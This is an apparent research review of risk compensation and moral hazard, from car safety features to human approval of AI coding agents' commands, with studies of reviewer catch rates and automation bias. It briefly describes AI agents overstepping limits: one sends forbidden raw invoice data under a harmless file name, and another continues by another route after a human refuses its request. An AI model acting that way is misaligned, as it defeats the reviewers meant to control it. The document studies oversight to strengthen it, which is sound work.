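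Two experiments that Vrolix describes suggest that some people do drive faster with a belt on, which is compatible with a null result of this kind. Streff and Geller had volunteers drive go-carts around a track with and without a belt. Those who started without one and then put it on sped up. Janssen sent drivers along 105 km of Dutch motorway and found that people who normally went unbelted drove faster when they had to wear a belt. In a follow-up, new wearers still drove faster and also followed other cars more closely. Both findings concern people who had just started wearing a belt. Habitual wearers have nothing recent to compare their belt with, so a small response among new wearers could easily go undetected in a country's death rate.

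### When people respond to a safeguard

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund reviewed the evidence on risk compensation. Vrolix sets out the four conditions he proposed for judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure. They must notice the measure, it must affect them (for example, by making a task easier or making them feel safer), they must have a motive to change their behaviour, and they must be free to do so. Drivers usually have that freedom because police enforce most traffic laws loosely.

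The conditions rule out the psychologist Gerald Wilde's more sweeping theory of risk homeostasis. Wilde holds that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it, so a safety measure that doesn't change the target has no lasting benefit. His standard example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Casualties fell sharply while drivers were nervous, then returned to their old level within about a year. The example shows that people take more care when a road feels strange, but it doesn't establish that they offset every gain in safety. The fall in occupant deaths after seat belt laws is also hard to reconcile with a full offset.

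Several researchers have added that drivers compensate more for equipment that prevents crashes than for equipment that makes crashes less harmful, which follows from Hedlund's first two conditions. A driver feels the effect of better brakes at every junction but gets no such feedback from an airbag.

### Brakes that drivers feel and brakes they don't

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer. In the early 1980s they were rare and had done well in tests. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports a study in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without them. Random assignment makes the design strong because cautious people often choose safer cars, which makes ordinary comparisons misleading. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving in 1985 and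 1986.

The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference was not statistically significant. According to Vrolix, their drivers also went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and forced other road users into more sudden manoeuvres. Another year of the company's records again showed no overall difference in accidents, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. One fleet has too few accidents to rule out a modest benefit.

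Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the road between Oslo and its airport. They found that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 90 km/h, the difference is about 15 metres.

NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, lent ordinary drivers instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one month without. The brakes had no significant effect on speed, acceleration, steering, following distance or overtaking. Hedlund's conditions might explain why the taxi studies had different results. Taxi drivers earn more by arriving sooner, and they learn what the brakes can do by driving all day. Someone who borrows a car for a month has less to gain and may never brake hard enough to notice the difference.

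Anti-lock brakes can make some crashes more common without anyone driving worse. In another study that Vrolix reviews, Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, cars with these brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps only because they stop faster than the cars following them. On dry roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to run into a moving car ahead. This is better evidence of compensation, because better brakes alone should not cause such an increase. Farmer and colleagues found that crashes involving General Motors cars with anti-lock brakes killed fewer people outside those cars but more of their occupants, the reverse of the shift that Peltzman described.

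Airbags fit the conditions less well because drivers get no feedback from them. Even so, insurance data from around 1990 showed injury claims rising for most car models that had just acquired airbags. Those models may have attracted different buyers. A later study avoided that problem by tracking the same drivers in Washington State for five years from 1992. One of its researchers, Fred Mannering, told Purdue News that riskier driving was enough to cancel the "modest technological benefits of airbags and antilock brakes". This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that people compensate only for what they can feel. Drivers may respond to knowing that they have an airbag, especially when airbags are new and heavily advertised.

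Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, acts only when the driver has failed to brake for a car ahead, so most drivers rarely encounter it. In *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller reports that systems combining a warning with automatic braking cut rear-end crashes in half, while a warning alone cuts them by 27%. If drivers relax because of automatic braking, the added risk is much smaller than the benefit.

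### Cars that steer themselves while the driver watches

A driver using partial automation is in a position closer to that of an engineer supervising an AI agent. The car holds its lane, speed and following distance, and the driver must watch and be ready to take over. Manufacturers mostly sell partial automation as a convenience, but many owners think of it as a safety feature.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows the car for traffic ahead, changes how fast people drive. For *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering*, Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022) lent cars to 40 drivers around Boston for about four weeks. Drivers using adaptive cruise control had a 95% probability of speeding, compared with 77% when they drove manually, and they exceeded the limit by an average of 7.0 mph instead of 6.1 mph. According to The Hill's *Study links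 adaptive cruise control to increased crash risk*, the researchers calculated that the extra speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. This figure covers only the effect of speed. In other field studies, the same technology was associated with longer following distances and fewer lane changes, which should make crashes less likely.

Partial automation also changes how closely people watch the road. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 people who each drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. Drivers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or handle a phone with the system on than when driving manually. In two of the three groups, this distraction increased in the second half of the month. The third group drove after Volvo had made the car's warnings to hold the wheel more urgent, yet its members were distracted more than 30% of the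 time with the system on. That group was also recruited under a different rule, based on weekly highway mileage, and its training stressed the system's benefits while the others' stressed its limits, so the result does not show that the stronger warnings failed.

In a study of Tesla's Autopilot, drivers adapted to the safeguard itself. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it displayed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, describes in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) how 14 people new to the system behaved over a month and some 12,000 miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose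 by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%.

Drivers looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often around each reminder, and they had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel to pass the check. A manager who saw only the second number might think that they had become more attentive. About half of the 3,858 warnings interrupted drivers who were already complying by keeping a hand on the wheel.

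Drivers who speed more and pay less attention might also crash more. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) uses police records from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 to compare Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation. Compared with Nissans that had neither system, rear-end crash rates were 49% lower for those with automatic emergency braking and 62% lower for those that also had partial automation (IIHS, 2024). But the apparent extra benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the automation and its steering often doesn't work. The difference was also greatest in the dark, and Nissans with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. For the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to crashes in which a car left its lane.

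The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, had studied insurance claims for the same models and found no added benefit from partial automation either. BMWs with adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer claims for damage to others' property, compared with 13% fewer for those with emergency braking alone. However, Cicchino found that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better emergency brake.

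Cameras show that partial automation makes driving riskier, but there is no visible increase in crashes. The automation may prevent about as many crashes as inattention causes, or drivers may use it too rarely for either effect to show. The records can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they show which cars had the system but not whether it was on. Mueller, whose page covers research up to late 2026, still concludes that nobody knows whether partial automation improves safety.

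Drivers' response to partial automation may depend partly on how much trouble it is to intervene. Some systems stay on when the driver corrects the steering, while others switch off and the driver must restart them. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose systems stay on were 40 to 48% less likely to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These are stated intentions, and different makes attract different people, but it is plausible that drivers intervene less when doing so takes more effort.

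### Racing drivers and cyclists

Risk compensation is especially likely in stock-car racing, because drivers know exactly what protection they have and aggressive driving wins races and prize money. In a 2007 study of NASCAR, the main American series, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. In 2010 Adam Pope and Robert Tollison studied the head and neck restraint that NASCAR made compulsory in 2001. The restraint protected drivers from the worst injuries, but they found that accidents increased after its introduction. These results are good evidence that the effect exists, but they provide little evidence of its size among commuters, who don't win prize money by driving aggressively.

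Helmets should change cyclists' behaviour relatively little. A helmet is easy to notice, but it doesn't help anyone ride, and most cyclists have little reason to ride closer to danger. Schleinitz (2018) fitted cameras and speed recorders to the bicycles of 76 people, who wore helmets on 56% of their trips. They wore helmets more often on longer trips, where speeds differed for other reasons. After the analysis accounted for this, helmet use had no significant association with speed. In 2019 Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three were mixed, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

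The laboratory experiment in Gamble and Walker's *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016) is harder to fit into Hedlund's scheme. Participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in the helmet scored higher on tests of risk taking and sensation seeking, although nobody had described the helmet as protection and the tests involved no physical danger. If this is right, a safeguard can lead people to take risks that it does nothing to reduce, without their thinking about it. But in most studies, real cyclists don't seem to take more risks when they wear helmets. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a 2023 study from Israel, cites exceptions, including one in which men, but not women, rode faster in a helmet. The helmet experiment is weak evidence that engineers will become less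 cautious in general when their work has to pass an approval gate.

### When someone else decides the exposure

In the cases so far, the protected person also chooses the risk. With flood defences, other people make that choice. Since the geographer Gilbert White's work in the 1940s, researchers have described how levees encourage building on the land behind them. The planners who permit the new houses and the developers who build them decide how many people will be exposed to flooding if the levee fails, even if the residents themselves are careful.

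Suppose a town of 1,000 houses floods on average once every 20 years, and a levee reduces this to once in 100 years. If the council then lets the town grow to 5,000 houses, the expected number of flooded houses per year is 50, the same as before. But each flood now hits 5,000 houses instead of 1,000, after decades in which the levee seemed to have solved the problem. The town may still have gained, since people wanted somewhere to live. Whether the growth is also moral hazard depends on who pays after the flood. A council that collects taxes from the new houses while the national government pays for disaster relief has a reason to allow too many houses.

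Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, has caused a more bitter dispute. American states passed laws that made the drug easier to obtain, and in 2018 the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared places before and after the laws. They reported more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, and no overall fall in deaths. They suggested that some people used opioids more dangerously because an overdose had become easier to survive. Daniel Rees and colleagues studied the same kind of law but found fewer opioid deaths.

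Critics in public health objected that the date of a law is a poor measure of whether anyone near an overdose has naloxone. The laws also spread at about the same time as fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, which could raise deaths and emergency visits whatever drug users thought about naloxone. An emergency visit can also be a success, since a person who would have died may now reach hospital. The dispute is therefore a weak basis for general claims about moral hazard, but it does show how easily researchers can attribute harm to a safeguard that was only introduced at the same time.

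An organisation that deploys an AI agent behind an approval gate resembles the council more than the cyclist, and it usually meets all four of Hedlund's conditions. It notices the gate because it pays for it. The gate affects it by removing a reason to withhold permissions. It has a motive to expand the agent's use, since more automated work saves money, and it is free to do so unless a regulator, customer or insurer has fixed what the agent may do. The engineer who approves the agent's actions has less freedom. If they don't set the volume of work, they can respond mainly by reading less carefully, much as the Tesla drivers paid less attention.

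These conditions predict that a deployer will respond, but not how much. The response could be worse than in driving, because a taxi driver who brakes on ice finds out at once what the brakes can do, while a deployer may rely for months on a catch rate it has only assumed. Testing the gate with harmless commands that look dangerous removes part of this information problem, and limiting the agent's permissions before installing the gate removes part of the deployer's freedom to respond.

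### People who apply the safeguard to themselves

Drivers and councils respond to protection from physical harm. Other safeguards are meant to restrain the person who carries them out, and the best-known experiment on these concerns the disclosure of conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jar closely before suggesting a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

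Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know of the conflict, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. Guessers who learned of the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so their guesses were worse and the advisers earned more than without disclosure.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects to be discounted may exaggerate to make up for it, as a seller raises the asking price before haggling. Or the adviser may feel that a guesser who has been warned has no right to complain. The second explanation is closer to moral hazard, because it shifts responsibility to the person who was warned. A company that tells its engineers that an agent makes mistakes, and that they must check everything, could likewise come to feel that they have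 no right to complain if it ships a worse agent. But the experiment used strangers, small sums and a single meeting, whereas an adviser who expects to see a client again has a reputation to lose.

Psychologists have studied *moral licensing*, in which people who have done something good feel they have earned some leeway and then allow themselves something worse. In an early experiment in 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that participants who had been given the chance to reject sexist statements were afterwards more willing to prefer a man for a stereotypically male job. If the effect were large and general, a team that had just built a good safeguard might feel entitled to relax elsewhere.

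Later work has made the licensing effect look smaller. Irene Blanken and colleagues, whose own attempts to repeat one well-known licensing experiment had failed, combined 91 studies in 2015 and found a modest average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish, which inflates such averages. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, they found an effect of about 0.2 with one method and none with another. The disclosure result does not depend on licensing, because advisers could have exaggerated for purely strategic reasons.

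People who adopt one safe behaviour sometimes adopt others too. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe two groups of delivery drivers who both met a safety target. The group that had chosen its own target also began to use turn signals and seat belts more, although nobody had asked them to. They also cite people who wore masks outdoors early in the COVID-19 pandemic where no rule required it, and who kept further away from others. Careful people probably do both, so this example is weak evidence that one behaviour caused the other. The drivers are better evidence, and Garza and colleagues think the sense of choice made the difference. If they are right, engineers who helped decide which commands need approval would be less likely to relax elsewhere than engineers who had the same requirements imposed on them.

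## Experiments on whether reviewers can judge what they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how often people reject dangerous commands when asked for approval. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with the company's agent and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

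Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check (Anthropic's "auto mode") blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The break-even arithmetic for extra use, above, takes its two catch rates from this experiment. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

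The testers and the check also tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The check let 116 through, and the testers refused only six of those. At their average rate they would have refused about 16. Having the testers review what the check let through would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Several features of the study probably made the testers look worse than engineers at work. They were in a test environment, not their own code, so approving a dangerous command had no real consequences. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused, though a check that refused everything would have a catch rate of 100%. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the danger was supposed to be obvious. The result is good evidence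 that people can click through a plain warning, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often an engineer would do so when the command threatens the company's live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

A reviewer can miss a dangerous command because the prompt leaves out necessary information, because the reviewer lacks the expertise to use it, because there is no time, or because dangerous commands are too rare to sustain attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar framework for human oversight, based on whether overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly and are able to act. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous and its testers were professionals, so a lack of information or expertise is unlikely to explain most of the failures. Rarity is a better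 candidate, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. But the experiment did not vary the number of dangerous commands, and people who reach a fiftieth prompt may differ from those who don't.

### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The paper calls them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording than the audio, as a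 further clue to the malfunction.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians caught 58% of its errors there. Guessing at random would have caught 50%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 said so.

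The experiment also tested a popular remedy called *cognitive forcing*, in which reviewers must make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. A random half of the physicians classified each recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. In the last block this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the gap could be due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that forcing didn't help than that it did harm.

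In the forced group, the physicians' first, unaided answers did not become less accurate as the experiment went on, so by the end they were replacing correct answers with wrong ones. Their confidence in those first answers still fell, and faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led the physicians to doubt their own judgment before they doubted the AI.

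None of the four causes explains this well. The physicians could replay the recording as often as they liked. From the second block onwards, at least four in ten of the AI's answers were wrong, so true alarms were common. Neither experience nor self-rated skill changed the results. Automation bias is a more likely explanation. However, the blocks always came in the same order and the last one combined two faults, so it is unclear which fault the physicians were reacting to. They also had no patient in front of them and none of the other information a clinic would provide. Real malfunctions are usually less abrupt, which should make them harder to notice.

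### Reviewers who know better

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers would correct a wrong mark when they had all the information they needed to spot it. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list stating which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. For the rest only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers were also randomly assigned to be told that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

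When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers' own marks averaged 1.4 points from the fair mark if a colleague had supposedly given the 5, and 1.6 points if an AI had. The AI label made this error 22% larger after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Teachers who thought the grader was competent were more inclined to let a harsh mark stand, but the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks.

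This experiment isolates deference to the source, since the answer was on the screen and only the label differed. The effect is real but small, at about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. More surprisingly, the teachers' marks were far from the fair mark under either label. Some of that gap may be ordinary disagreement about marking, because no group marked the exercise without a suggested score.

Reviewers can let a bad recommendation through for reasons other than deference. The European Union relies on human oversight to stop AI from discriminating, and its Joint Research Centre tested whether that works. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or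 a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

Some professionals chose between applicants without an AI. Others had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warning made no difference to how often they followed it. When either AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, but this was enough to change the outcome. Those without an AI favoured women, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender preference but not the preference by nationality.

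The reviewers here knew exactly what was wrong with the system, so a lack of information about it can't be the cause. They didn't trust the AI blindly either. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as averse to algorithms, because they often overrode even good advice to suit their own preferences, although most would have earned more by following either AI throughout. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The generic AI also predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one, so a professional who followed it could expect to earn a little more, while the applicant who lost out because of her gender was harmed. This is an ordinary moral hazard, and helping reviewers see the system's faults more clearly would not remove it.

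HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates to interview, with advice from an AI. Their choices followed the AI's racial bias.

### What the reviewer can see

To isolate the effect of missing information, an experiment has to hold the requests constant and change only what the prompt displays. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) did this with requests that look harmless on their own. In one, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Some steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file named "report.csv". The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice data.

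Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. They used one of four displays, with 20 people per display:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
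| User's instructions and a full log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing reviewers the full log instead of the short description cut mistaken approvals by about two fifths. Arranging the facts may have helped further, but the data are compatible with anything from an improvement of 20 percentage points to a decline of four. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers who had every relevant fact still approved a quarter to a third of the forbidden requests, so a lack of information explains only some of the mistaken approvals.

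The volunteers were unpaid, recruited through social media and protecting an imaginary user. But similar gaps in information contributed to 31 of the 290 incidents that Zhong and colleagues studied.

Reviewers also take longer when they are given more information. At the median speeds in the table, 300 prompts take about 80 minutes with the short description and more than three hours with the full log. A deployer that improves the display without reducing the number of prompts may give reviewers enough information but too little time to use it.

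### What skill adds

A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of expertise. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 20%, 25% and 46%, respectively.

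Experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy when the AI was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. A hospital that measured accuracy only when the AI was right could not tell which reviewers were likely to catch the AI's errors. However, even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. Readers were also not randomly assigned to levels of experience, so something other than experience may explain the difference between the groups.

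Reviewers may also spot an error without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos, and the researchers planted errors in the ratings they gave experts to check. The experts disputed 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. But they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, barely more than the 17% where it was right.

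### Time and rare alarms

None of these experiments compared reviewers who had a deadline with reviewers who didn't, so the evidence that lack of time causes failures comes mainly from what people say about their own work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners described giving up on reviewing what an agent had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Their accounts are plausible, but they don't separate the effect of time pressure from the other two causes, and people may rather blame a deadline than admit that they were bored.

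Reviewing is hard when dangerous commands are rare, partly because most refusals can be mistakes. In the earlier example, four commands in every 1,000 are dangerous. A reviewer who performed like the EduPanel experts would catch 44% of the dangerous commands and wrongly refuse 10% of the harmless ones, stopping about two dangerous commands and 100 harmless ones. More than 98% of the refusals would be mistakes, and each mistake would delay the work.

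Whether such a reviewer is worth having depends on the costs. Let $q$ be the share of commands that are dangerous, $d$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of harmless commands refused. A dangerous command that runs costs $H$, and a needless refusal costs $D$. Leaving aside the time spent reading, review pays when

$$q\,d\,H>(1-q)\,f\,D$$

With the numbers above, review is worthwhile for the company only if $H$ is at least 57 times $D$. A deleted customer database easily exceeds that, so the company should want the review. But if the reviewer bears all of each delay and only a tenth of the harm, review is worthwhile for the reviewer only if $H$ is at least about 570 times $D$. Between those two thresholds, the reviewer is better off approving commands without checking them, and the company is worse off. This range widens as dangerous commands become rarer, so their rarity increases the reviewer's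 temptation to skip the check as well as wearing down attention.

The formula also suggests that laboratory studies may overstate how often reviewers refuse dangerous requests in practice. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were forbidden, which lowers the break-even value of $H$ to less than a quarter of $D$ and makes refusing an easy decision. Even with the least informative display, their volunteers refused 45% of forbidden requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, although Anthropic's commands were more obviously dangerous. The people and tasks also differed, so this comparison doesn't prove that the share of forbidden requests caused the gap. A proper test would give randomly chosen groups the same dangerous commands mixed with different numbers of harmless ones.

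### When review improves on the system

In a diagnosis, overriding a correct answer may cost as much as accepting a wrong one. If the system is right a share $p$ of the time, the condition above then becomes

$$\frac{d}{f}>\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The EduPanel experts' ratio of $d$ to $f$ is 4.4. Such a reviewer would improve any system that is right less than about 81% of the time and make a more accurate one worse. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study showed the same pattern. When the AI was 90% accurate, they were right 81% of the time, so patients would have done better with the AI alone. When it was 60% accurate or less, the physicians did better than the AI but would have done better still by ignoring it, which suggests that a skilled reviewer of a poor system may be more useful doing the job unaided.

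Reviewers also do better when they have information that doesn't come from the system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons judged how five language models had handled 15 complex heart cases. After seeing reference answers written by experts, the surgeons withdrew their approval in 7.6% of ratings and granted it in 2.6%. The reference answers mostly exposed faults that the surgeons had accepted because the reasoning sounded plausible. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a list of everything a command will delete, produced by a separate program. Hossain and colleagues' display similarly uses a separate monitor, which records what the agent did rather than relying on the agent's own account.

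Teams that check published research have independent information of this kind because they can rerun the analysis. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of assessing whether results in quantitative social science can be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by an AI, but no better than teams without AI.

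Experts do not always defer to machines. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read heart ultrasound scans with and without an AI's advice, and none of them consistently accepted it. But independence helps only when reviewers reject bad advice, and the cardiologists who accepted more of the AI's advice generally improved more, although the average gain across all five was not statistically significant.

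### Testing the remedies

Explanations may not help a reviewer spot a faulty recommendation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which clinicians who received systematically biased predictions were 61.7% accurate. With explanations, they were 63.9% accurate, an improvement that was not statistically significant.

Training reviewers has also had disappointing results. The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx describes 44 physicians who completed 20 hours of instruction on how language models work and how to spot their errors. Half of them then received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate mistakes in three of six cases, and they were still drawn towards the wrong answers. Because all 44 had taken the course, the study didn't test whether they would have done worse without it, but it does rule out training as a complete solution. Awareness of danger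 may not help much either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because the heaviest users hear of more incidents and also face the most approval prompts.

Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving people data on their own performance and possible biases. This is sensible, since the professionals had no way to learn from their mistakes, but the experiment did not test it.

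Planted errors could supply such feedback. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, argues that any executive who relies on human oversight should plant known errors in the work and measure how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic and the EduPanel researchers did much the same in their experiments, so the method works as a measurement. Neither tested whether reviewers who expect planted errors pay closer attention.

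There is some reason to think they would. Adding 20 planted commands to every 1,000 in the earlier example would make about one refusal in ten correct, instead of one in 58. But measuring one engineer's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted commands, or some 5,000 commands in all. The planted commands must also be as hard to spot as real ones. In the EduPanel experiment, large errors were caught nearly twice as often as small ones, so a company that plants only glaring errors will overestimate its reviewers.

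Another option is to screen commands with an automated check, but the result depends on which commands a person then reviews. If the check stops 89% of dangerous commands and the person reviews everything it lets through, fewer than one in 2,000 of the commands they see is dangerous, and their attention would probably suffer even more. If the person instead reviews only what the check stops, and the check wrongly stops 1% of harmless commands, they see about 14 of every 1,000 commands, and about a quarter of those are dangerous. They have time to read each one, and enough are dangerous that they have reason to take the alarms seriously. Auto mode partly works this way, since after a block the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user.

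Under this arrangement, nobody reviews the dangerous commands that the check misses, but Anthropic's testers caught hardly any of those anyway. The greater risk is that reviewers overrule the check when it is right. If they refuse only three quarters of the dangerous commands it sends them, the combined catch rate falls from 89% to 67%. A refusal also has to stop the agent. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit.

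## Records of how approval works in daily use

Anthropic's paid testers had no stake in the code they were protecting, but records of everyday use cover far more people, working on their own projects. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic said the figure had reached 97% by August. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) looked at a week of command-line sessions with Amazon's agent, Kiro. The agent asked permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of those requests.

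### What an approval rate can reveal

Both companies cite these rates as a reason to let an automated check answer most prompts. But someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them, because most commands are harmless. Let $q$ again be the share of commands that are dangerous, $d$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of harmless commands refused. The approval rate is then

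$$A=1-qd-(1-q)f$$

If four commands in 1,000 are dangerous, an engineer who goes from approving all four to refusing all four lowers their approval rate by only 0.4 percentage points. An engineer who approves 97% of commands refuses 30 in every 1,000. Those 30 could include all four dangerous commands or none of them.

Nobody knows the true share of dangerous commands. The nearest figure comes from an Anthropic study of how independently agents work, which found, according to the newsletter Latent Space, that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Many of those will have been what the user wanted. If Kiro took irreversible actions at the same rate and always asked first, they would make up about 5% of its prompts. Users refused 2.9% of prompts, which is consistent with anything from careful judgment to hardly any.

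The rise from 93% to 97% is a little more informative, because a falling catch rate could explain all four points only if at least 4% of commands were dangerous to begin with. Most of the rise must therefore come from users refusing fewer harmless commands. Some users may have stopped reading the prompts. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Or the agent may have improved and proposed fewer commands that users disliked.

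The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, whereas most approval prompts show only a one-line raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). People evidently do refuse approval when they can understand the request. But most rejected plans are probably not dangerous, because users also reject plans to ask for something different.

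Public logs also show users intervening often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers had agreed to publish. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote some themselves.

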